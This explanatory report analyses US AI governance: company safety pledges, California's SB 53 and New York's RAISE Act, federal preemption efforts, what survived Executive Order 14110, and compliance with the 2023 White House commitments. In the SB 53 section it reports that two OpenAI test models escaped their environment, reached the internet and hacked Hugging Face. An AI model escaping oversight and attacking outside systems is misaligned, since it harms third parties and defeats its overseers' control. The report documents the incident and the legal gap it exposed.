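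Turner Lee's forecast is mainly about the government and is hard to check against companies' behaviour. Trivedi's is easier to test, because anyone can see whether public reports appear. It is also compatible with Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's expectation that companies would keep investing in much of this work, since a company could keep testing its models but publish less about the results.

### Replies from defenders of pledges

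Defenders can accept the inequality but dispute the numbers. The president has a lot of influence over p but does not control it. American states and the European Union can regulate too, and a company that drops a safeguard now may face a hostile Congress if an accident happens under the next president. The White House has tried to reduce the threat from the states. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 it recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

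Companies have reasons for restraint besides legal liability that the inequality leaves out. Innes and Sam (2008) list several from research on pollution. A company may hope to deter boycotts, or may want stricter standards because they would raise its rivals' costs. Other motives on their list depend on government. For example, a company may pollute less in the hope of facing fewer inspections, but it loses that incentive if the agency has stopped inspecting.

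Reputation may matter more than critics assume, especially at a company that recruited its staff by promising to take safety seriously. If r were 40 in the example, the developer would keep its pause commitment even with no threat of regulation. But r probably falls when several companies weaken their pledges at about the same time, since none of them stands out. A company with an unusually strong pledge may also be able to weaken it considerably and still compare well with its competitors.

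### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

If this view is right, the pledges that burden companies most should generally weaken first. Pause commitments and tests that delay a launch should go early, while bounty programmes and research grants continue. Most of the change should come after the election of November 2024, when companies could see that federal policy was about to change. It may not be immediate, because a company may wait until a pledge is about to become a burden. Companies should also become less open about their testing, but keep more of their promises where a regulator is still watching, as in Europe.

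The race argument alone would predict a different pattern, in which companies loosen their rules after competitors release strong models, whoever is president. A return of federal pressure should distinguish the two explanations. If the threat of regulation was sustaining the pledges, companies should start making stronger ones when it returns. If only competition matters, they should keep weakening their pledges until their rivals are constrained too.

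## The case that only legislation lasts, and the state laws that test it

Companies can rewrite their pledges and presidents can revoke orders, so some people conclude that only legislation lasts. Repealing a state law normally requires majorities in both chambers and the governor's signature, the same as passing one.

An executive order can be fragile even before a president signs it. In May 2026, the White House called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony, to which Trump had invited the leaders of five AI companies. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning to object. The draft would have let developers voluntarily submit new models for government review before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that, at least under this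 administration, "stability on AI policy will have to come from Congress". Kevin Frazier had argued for private governance in 2025. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June.

A statute can also bind a company's rivals. The invented developer in the previous section loses 40 if it pauses alone but only 10 if its rival pauses too. If a law made both pause, the developer would comply even without the threat of further regulation, because it would lose 10 by pausing and 15 in reputation by breaking the rule. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund apply similar reasoning to Anthropic, which blamed competition when it loosened its safety framework in February 2026. They write that if competition is the core problem, Anthropic should push for stronger regulation "according to its own logic".

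Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, adds that officials without a suitable statute have to improvise. In June 2026 they used export controls, which Congress had not designed for AI models, and in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from the public without due process. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI safety, though California, New York and Illinois have.

### What California and New York require

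The state laws build on the safety frameworks that companies already had. In the findings of *SB 53* (2025), California lawmakers acknowledged that major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

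| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, also with a $500 million revenue test |
| Safety framework | Write one, publish it, comply with it and review it every year | Implement one, publish it and adhere to it |
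| New models | Publish a report by the time of release, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | Substantially the same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation in one law firm's summary |
| Enforcement | State attorney general | Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules |
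| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same 10²⁶ threshold. Smaller companies that train models this large have lighter duties under SB 53 and are exempt from its civil penalty. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also protects safety staff who report dangers or violations.

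The penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue just above the $500 million threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for one violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

New York's original text covered developers based on how much they spent on computing, but lawmakers agreed to replace that test with the revenue one, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The state gives its regulator more power than California does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the financial services department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. Developers also have to report incidents sooner in New York, which Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*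 presents as another unique state standard. The law firms' summaries differ slightly on penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* puts the cap at $1 million per violation, but Cooley lists penalties among New York's additions to California's model.

Illinois went further in one respect, by requiring outside audits. Bullock approves of the design but doubts it will work, since the companies pay their own auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Auditors may compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

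### What a developer can still change

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, securing model weights and using outside assessors. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards should be, and it does not require a pause commitment. xAI complies by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework, which describes its practices in cursory and general terms.

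A developer may also rewrite its framework whenever it likes, without approval or advance notice. If it makes a "material modification", a term the law does not define (DLA Piper, 2025), it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a developer could remove a pause commitment on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change weeks later. It would still have to publish its risk summaries by the release, and a court might hold it to the version of the framework that was public at the time.

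A developer can no longer safely keep a rule on its website and ignore it. Before 2026, a company that did so risked its reputation and perhaps a difficult FTC case about deceiving consumers. Now California's attorney general has to show only that the company failed to follow its own framework, not that anyone was misled. This makes breaking a rule riskier but leaves rewriting it almost as easy as before. Companies may respond by changing their frameworks more often, or by wording them more vaguely so that they are harder to break.

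Anthropic has dealt with the problem by keeping its voluntary commitments and its legal compliance in separate documents. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a voluntary framework, and says it addresses legal requirements in California, New York and the European Union through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from the RSP. It published its reasons even though the policy was voluntary.

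A company with two documents can set ambitious goals in one without risking a fine for missing them, but it can also keep its most burdensome promises outside the law. Even so, the law may still apply to the RSP. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a court could decide that this describes the RSP too. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in, so Anthropic could break the law by claiming to follow the RSP while ignoring it.

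### The first year of SB 53

Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged a breach by OpenAI. The company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project claimed that the framework required extra safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

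OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model did not. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

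Under a purely voluntary framework, this dispute would have been about OpenAI's good faith. SB 53 made it about a possible violation punishable by a fine. But OpenAI had written the disputed sentence, and it defended itself by explaining what it had meant. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

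A more serious gap in SB 53 appeared in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is partly because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the late amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the hack a mistake.

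In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The company had fought Wiener's stronger bill in 2024 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. The request makes some commercial sense because OpenAI was already slowing some of its own work for safety reasons, and the extended law would require its rivals to monitor their models too.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). If the incident fell outside SB 53, any case about the hack itself would probably have to rest on other laws.

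### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the summer of 2025, Congress nearly barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and House Republicans later failed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order cannot repeal a state law. To defeat one in court, the task force has to show that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and Congress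 has passed no statute on frontier AI safety that SB 53 could conflict with.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the FTC had no authority to pre-empt state law.

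Congress does have the power, and its members have offered more in return for using it since the ten-year ban failed:

- In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years, and create federal requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and audits.
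- In July they introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act. This would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
- On 19 November, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. New York's 72-hour deadline would then survive if Congress chose a longer one.

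Bullock considers the June draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but thinks passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He expects courts would apply its ban on state laws to much more than the three frontier safety laws, including a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The ban would also stop states from passing stronger laws through 2029, while models become more capable. He would accept a narrower trade, with federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents replacing state rules on the same subjects.

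Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. By the end of November, no federal statute had overridden the state laws, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January.

### How statutes can fail

The federal campaign has not overridden SB 53, but an act of Congress easily could, because the law's own terms make it inapplicable wherever federal law pre-empts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a federal agency might be able to weaken it for a particular company without Congress.

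Legislatures can also undo their own laws, as Colorado's did. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination by automated systems. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and on 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing it while xAI's request for an injunction was pending. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). It requires businesses to notify people before automated systems help make important decisions about them, and to explain unfavorable decisions and let people appeal them. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

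Colorado's original law was controversial from the start, so federal pressure may not fully explain the retreat. The law was still harder to undo than Executive Order 14110, since opponents needed two years, a lawsuit and a new vote. Legislation therefore offers some protection, but not much when companies and the federal government both want to weaken it.

A law can also stay in force but achieve little if no one enforces it. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, so a future attorney general who is friendly to the industry, or whose office is short of money, could leave violations unpunished. Bullock points out that state agencies have far less expertise in complex technical regulation than the federal government. But federal capacity depends on the administration, and he doubts that the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, who has signalled scepticism about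 AI safety concerns, would make enforcing such rules a priority.

Finally, a law can lock in a definition that technology outgrows. SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, so a developer that built a dangerous model with less would escape the law. A company can quickly lower such a threshold in its own framework, but it can also raise it. California has tried to avoid the problem by requiring its Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which lawmakers would have to pass.

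## What became of each requirement of Executive Order 14110

Some of Executive Order 14110's requirements existed only because Biden had signed it. Others had produced finished guidance by January 2025, and a few repeated instructions that Congress had already given. After the revocation, the requirements for AI developers lapsed or stayed unfinished, but most of those for the government's own use of AI survived in some form.

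### Work finished before the revocation

On the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House announced that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than a hundred in all. This was the administration's assessment of its own work. In September 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had examined 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and hiring and found that agencies had met all of them.

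An agency could complete some actions without changing anything, though. For example, the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the State Department 120 days to "consider" several changes to visa rules, but didn't require it to make them.

Some of the more ambitious work was due after the order was revoked in January 2025. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had 540 days, until April 2025, to set up four new AI research institutes. Commerce had 240 days to write a report on labelling AI-generated content and another 180 to write guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. If each office used all its time, OMB's deadline would have been June 2025.

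Biden had also wanted to make some safety guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory. Homeland Security had 180 days to add AI risks to its guidelines for infrastructure owners, and the White House then had another 240 days to coordinate steps towards requiring the guidelines. That schedule ended in late December 2024, when Biden had four weeks left in office, far too little time for ordinary rulemaking.

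| Requirement | What stood behind it | By 20 January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on models above 10²⁶ operations | The order, using the Defense Production Act | Pilot survey done, permanent rule proposed | Lapsed |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | The order, emergency powers and a Trump order of 2021 | Rule proposed | Biden's instruction lapsed; the 2021 order stayed |
| Federal testing of models | A Commerce Department decision | AI Safety Institute at work | Became CAISI in June 2025 |
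| Safeguards on agencies' own AI (M-24-10) | Two statutes and the order | In force | M-25-21 replaced it on 3 April 2025 and kept most safeguards |
| Rules for buying AI (M-24-18) | A statute and the order | In force | M-25-22 replaced it on 3 April 2025 |
| Chief AI officers | The order and M-24-10 | In place at 57 or more agencies | Kept |
| Public inventories of agencies' AI | A statute and a Trump order of 2020 | More than 2,000 uses listed | Kept |
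| NIST guidance | Mostly the order | Main guides published | Stayed published |
| DNA synthesis screening | The order | Framework published | Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 |
| National AI research resource | The order; a statute had only set up a planning group | Pilot running | Continued |
| Civil rights and labour guidance | The order and older laws | Largely published | Trump reversed much of the policy behind it |

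### Reports on large models

The reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to demand information from industry but does not require it to ask about AI. When Trump revoked Biden's order, officials kept the power to demand this information but no longer had to use it.

The Commerce Department began collecting reports before it had a permanent rule. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also ran a pilot survey that year. Some companies therefore probably did report, but the government did not publish their names or answers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reports changed any decision.

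In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting version of the reporting duty. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added the duty to the bureau's existing regulations on surveys of the defence industry. Developers above the threshold would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* adds that they would also have had to answer the bureau's questions.

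The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal kept Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models but narrowed the definition of a large computing cluster by raising the connection speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. In its announcement, the bureau called the information it would collect "vital" for ensuring that AI was safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried a limited risk of misuse.

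The proposal came out more than ten months after Biden signed the order and eight weeks before the election. The bureau had not finished the rule when Biden left office. A final rule would have been harder to remove, but it might not have lasted long, because its main legal basis, according to Steptoe, was the order itself, together with the Defense Production Act.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

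Commerce proposed the cloud rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Trump had ordered the identity checks on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, and Biden later added the reporting requirement.

This rule was also unfinished when Biden left office. Revoking his order removed the instruction about training runs but left Trump's older order in place, so Commerce still had to write rules on customer identity. Commerce had already gone four years without finalizing any under that order.

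### The review of January 2025

On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to lead a review of actions taken under Biden's order. According to the text in the Federal Register, they had to identify any that were, or might be, inconsistent with American dominance in AI or an obstacle to it.

This standard was broad enough to cover almost any safety requirement, although agencies still could not undo anything Congress had required. Trump told the officials to start immediately but set no deadline, and he did not require them to publish a list of their findings. The only documents he named were the two budget office memos, M-24-10 and M-24-18. Their replacements are the clearest result of the review, and they changed much less than the wording of Trump's order suggested.

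### The budget office memos

Well before Biden's order, the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write a memo on the government's use of AI. OMB had not issued one by 2022, so Congress essentially repeated the requirement in the Advancing American AI Act. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memo better known as M-24-10, cites both laws.

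In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compare M-24-10 with its replacement, M-25-21. They point out that the Biden White House released a 26-page draft of M-24-10 two days after the president signed the order, so OMB must have started work before the signing. Revoking the order therefore removed only one of M-24-10's three foundations.

| Subject | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
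|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 pages | 25 pages |
| AI that needs safeguards | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | One "high-impact" category, covering largely the same systems |
| Uses presumed to need them | Include medical devices, policing, benefits, elections and many uses in education | Elections and the education uses removed |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required; should show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives | Required; compares AI with the agency's existing process |
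| Discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination, "harmful bias" and losses of equity | Look for effects that may break civil rights law |
| Telling people that AI harmed their case | Required | Removed |
| Letting people opt out | Required | Removed |
| Human review and appeals | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| AI that does not meet the standard | Stop using it | Stop using it |
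| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Chief AI officers | Required | Required |
| Public inventory of uses | Required | Required |

The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, uses a fairly simple statistical model to estimate which patients are at risk. Both memos cover the model because neither exempts simple systems. The department has to test it, assess its effects and train the staff who use it. Under M-24-10, the department also had to notify people whom such a system had adversely affected. M-25-21 dropped that requirement but kept appeals, which are less useful to a patient who doesn't know that a model was involved.

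The change on discrimination is harder to assess. Merging the two categories made some of the old text redundant, and whoever rewrote the memo clearly wanted a shorter one. But the new memo omits the words "equity" and "bias", and Friedler and Selbst think the administration meant to weaken the protections. They also point to Executive Order 14281, in which Trump rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can discriminate, even unintentionally, by harming one group more than another. That theory matters a great deal for software. Agencies now have to look for illegal discrimination, but the president recognises fewer practices as discriminatory.

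Even so, Friedler and Selbst were struck more by the similarities than by the changes. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo, so she may be inclined to see its influence in the new one, but Brookings also found more continuity than change.

Their explanation is partly practical. Agencies had reported more than two thousand uses of AI by 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB could not write separate rules for each, and broad principles would have left every agency to guess what to do, so it needed something in between. Canada solves the same problem with a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines the precautions an official must take. The Trump administration could have switched to a similar scheme but kept Biden's.

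The Trump administration also had its own reasons to keep the requirement. In December 2020, Trump had signed Executive Order 13960, which set out nine principles for the government's use of AI and required agencies to list their uses. Biden never revoked that order, and Congress wrote its principles into the 2022 law. Some of the same people were also involved, including Lynne Parker, who spoke for the White House science office when the new memos came out and had worked on AI policy under both Trump and Biden.

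#### Chief AI officers and inventories

Biden's order required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and at least 57 agencies had done so by July 2024, according to Brookings. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) gave every agency 60 days to keep or name an officer. The job now puts more weight on speeding up the use of AI, but the officers still oversee the safeguards. They can waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would increase overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work, and agencies must normally publish a summary of each waiver.

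The inventories had firmer support, from both the 2022 law and Trump's 2020 order. When Friedler and Selbst wrote their article, it was unclear whether the new administration would keep the risk questions Biden's had added. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still required agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

M-25-21 may also keep some of this going after Trump leaves office. Agencies must publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036, a schedule set by the 2020 law, but the council of chief AI officers expires after five years unless OMB extends it.

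#### Rules for buying AI

M-25-22, the new memo on purchasing, kept most of its predecessor's principles, including competition among suppliers and attention to risk. Contracts must still ensure that high-impact AI meets the minimum safeguards. According to Brookings, the memo added that suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, and that agencies should buy American AI where they can. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office said the new policies would deal with "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

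These rules come closest to constraining AI companies, since a developer that wants federal customers has to accept the terms in their contracts. Brookings suggests that the effect could spread beyond government sales, because suppliers rarely keep separate standards for public and private customers. But the memos bind only the agencies, so a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore them. The safeguards also concern how an agency uses a system, and do not specify when a developer should hold back a dangerous model.

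#### Whether agencies complied

M-24-10 required agencies to have the safeguards in place by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI. M-25-21 replaced it four months after that deadline and gave agencies another year, during which they could run high-impact systems without finishing work that M-24-10 had already required.

Agencies also had some freedom to decide which systems counted as high-impact AI. FedScoop (2025) found that most used the memo's definition but differed in how elaborate their checks were and how closely they followed the required practices. M-25-21 also exempts small, temporary pilots if the chief AI officer certifies them.

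After the new deadline passed on 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration and the departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some uses or were still finishing the work, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use can be a legitimate correction, but it also lets an agency avoid the safeguards without making the system safer.

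### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to handle some of the work Biden's order required, such as guidelines on red-teaming, though the order did not mention an institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their new models before and after release. Congress had not passed a law establishing the institute, so the new administration could have closed it without legislation.

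Instead, on 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards had always been voluntary, so it is unclear whom they had limited. The department gave CAISI these main tasks:

- act as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research
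- make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
- help NIST write voluntary guidelines
- compare American and foreign AI systems, and look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

It is arguably misleading to say that an office survived if it kept its staff and budget but its purpose changed completely. The same objection applies to the chief AI officers, whose role M-25-21 keeps but with more emphasis on promoting AI.

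CAISI's stated mission only partly supports the objection. If a developer brought it a new model, CAISI would still test whether the model could help with biological weapons or hacking, under a voluntary agreement much like the earlier ones. Biden's order also named evading human control as a danger. CAISI's mission does not mention this, although it introduces its examples with "such as", so the list may not be complete.

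The work with other countries changed more. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute brought together similar bodies from abroad to cooperate on testing. Lutnick's department later gave CAISI the job of protecting American companies from foreign rules. A body with both duties might hesitate to publish a finding that would support a foreign regulator's case.

The tests continued, but the wider aim of advancing AI safety was no longer a stated purpose. A mission statement is weak evidence of what an office does each day, however. CAISI made new testing agreements with developers in 2026, which suggests that testing was not just carried over from the old institute.

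### Guidance from NIST and the patent office

In July 2024, NIST published its main guides, one on the risks of generative AI and one on the secure development of AI software, as the order required. Revoking the order did not withdraw them. In March 2025, after the revocation, NIST finished another of the order's tasks by publishing its final guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical method of releasing statistics about a group without exposing any one person's data.

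Unfinished guidance was in a weaker position. The AI Safety Institute had issued a second draft of its guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models in January 2025, days before Trump took office. Developers could still consult the draft, but the order no longer required anyone to complete it.

Agencies can also change guidance after finishing it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. Congress had told NIST in 2020 to write such a framework, and that mandate protects the framework's existence but not those passages. The patent office went further in November 2025, when it withdrew and replaced the guidance on AI-assisted inventions that it had published in February 2024 in response to Biden's order.

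### DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous virus. Biden's order told the White House science office to write a framework for screening customers and the sequences they request. The order affected DNA makers only indirectly, by making agencies that fund biological research require the scientists they paid to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.

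The science office published the framework in April 2024, and the funding condition was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He asked for stronger enforcement and for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, the same words Biden's order had used.

The government missed its August 2025 deadline for a new framework. Although two presidents had asked for nearly the same policy, laboratories still had only the old framework, which the government had promised to replace.

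### The national AI research resource

The National AI Research Resource gives researchers access to computing power, data and models that many universities cannot afford. Biden's order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot, and the agency launched it in January 2024 with help from other agencies and private companies.

Congress had set up a task force in 2020 to plan the National AI Research Resource but had not authorised the resource itself. The pilot continued under Trump anyway. His AI Action Plan supported a permanent version, and in 2025 the NSF invited proposals for a centre to run it. The programme fitted the new policy well because it helped American researchers without restricting anyone.

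### Civil rights and labour guidance

Trump also revoked two earlier orders that supported the equity provisions of Executive Order 14110. On 20 January 2025 he revoked Executive Order 14091, a Biden order on racial equity, which Friedler and Selbst identify as the source of the definition of algorithmic discrimination in M-24-10. The next day he revoked Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order that banned discrimination by federal contractors. Biden had told the Labor Department to advise those contractors on avoiding discrimination when they used AI in hiring, and that advice lost much of its purpose.

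The Labor Department published principles for employers in general in May 2024 and fuller best practices that October. They covered job losses, job quality and the collection of data about workers. Employers never had to follow them. The order also told agencies to consider encouraging the practices through their own programmes, which might have given them some force, but that instruction ended with the revocation.

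Some of the guidance only explained existing law. Biden wanted the department to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires this with or without guidance, so workers kept the right after Biden left office.

### How well legal form predicts survival

The clearest losses, such as the reporting duty, resulted from the requirements' legal form. Published documents lasted better because officials had to decide to withdraw them and then usually had to write replacements. The inventories and the memo on agencies' use of AI were best protected because Congress had required the executive branch to produce them.

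However, whether a statute required an action mattered more than whether a relevant statute existed. The Defense Production Act only permitted the reports, while the AI in Government Act required a memo. A president who dislikes a policy can leave a power unused much more easily than he can ignore an instruction from Congress.

The law alone doesn't explain what survived. No statute required CAISI, the chief AI officers or the research resource, but all three continued, apparently because the administration found them useful. Many of the requirements with the strongest legal support also suited the administration, since they concerned the government's own use of AI, which Trump had begun to regulate in 2020. It is therefore hard to tell how much the law helped requirements survive.

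The treatment of civil rights in M-25-21 is a better test because the law and the president's preferences conflicted. Friedler and Selbst argue that the administration could not remove the subject entirely, since the AI in Government Act and Executive Order 13960 both refer to it. The administration kept a duty to look for violations but reduced the duty to correct them to a vague requirement for "appropriate mitigations". Congress had not specified the safeguards in enough detail to preserve them.

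The reporting duty had neither kind of protection, because it burdened companies that the new president wanted to help and Congress had never required it. When it lapsed, the companies' promises on red-teaming and model weights were still in place.

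## Whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues' main result is that the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had publicly documented only about half of what they promised. They published their scores in August 2025 but stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump revoked the order. The scores therefore describe companies under Biden and provide a starting point for judging what happened later.

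### How the scoring worked

The commitments rarely specify how much a company must do to meet them. Wang and colleagues wrote 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, and based each on a verbatim excerpt from the commitments. They applied every indicator to all sixteen companies, making 480 decisions in total.

The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves, such as technical reports, blog posts and usage policies, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, for example o1 for OpenAI and Phi-4 for Microsoft. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

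One of the promises was to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to show that it restricted access to the weights themselves, since rules about data or code did not count. The researchers decided as follows:

- OpenAI had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. It got the point.
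- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention restricting access to weights. It got no point.
- Cohere had written that only authorised employees could reach its cloud infrastructure. It got no point, because infrastructure is not the same as weights.
- Apple had published nothing relevant and got no point.

OpenAI earned another point for storing weights securely but none for detecting insider threats, so it scored two out of three, or 67%, on this commitment. Overall, it met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%.

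A score of zero means only that the researchers could not find enough public evidence. Anthropic, for example, almost certainly limited which staff could copy its weights.

### Scores by company

The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. Other versions of the paper's abstract give the average as 52% or 54%. OpenAI came first, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nine companies scored between 37% and 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the evidence cutoff.

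The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Signing early probably mattered less than this gap suggests. Six of the seven were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, and they averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices fitted the commitments better.

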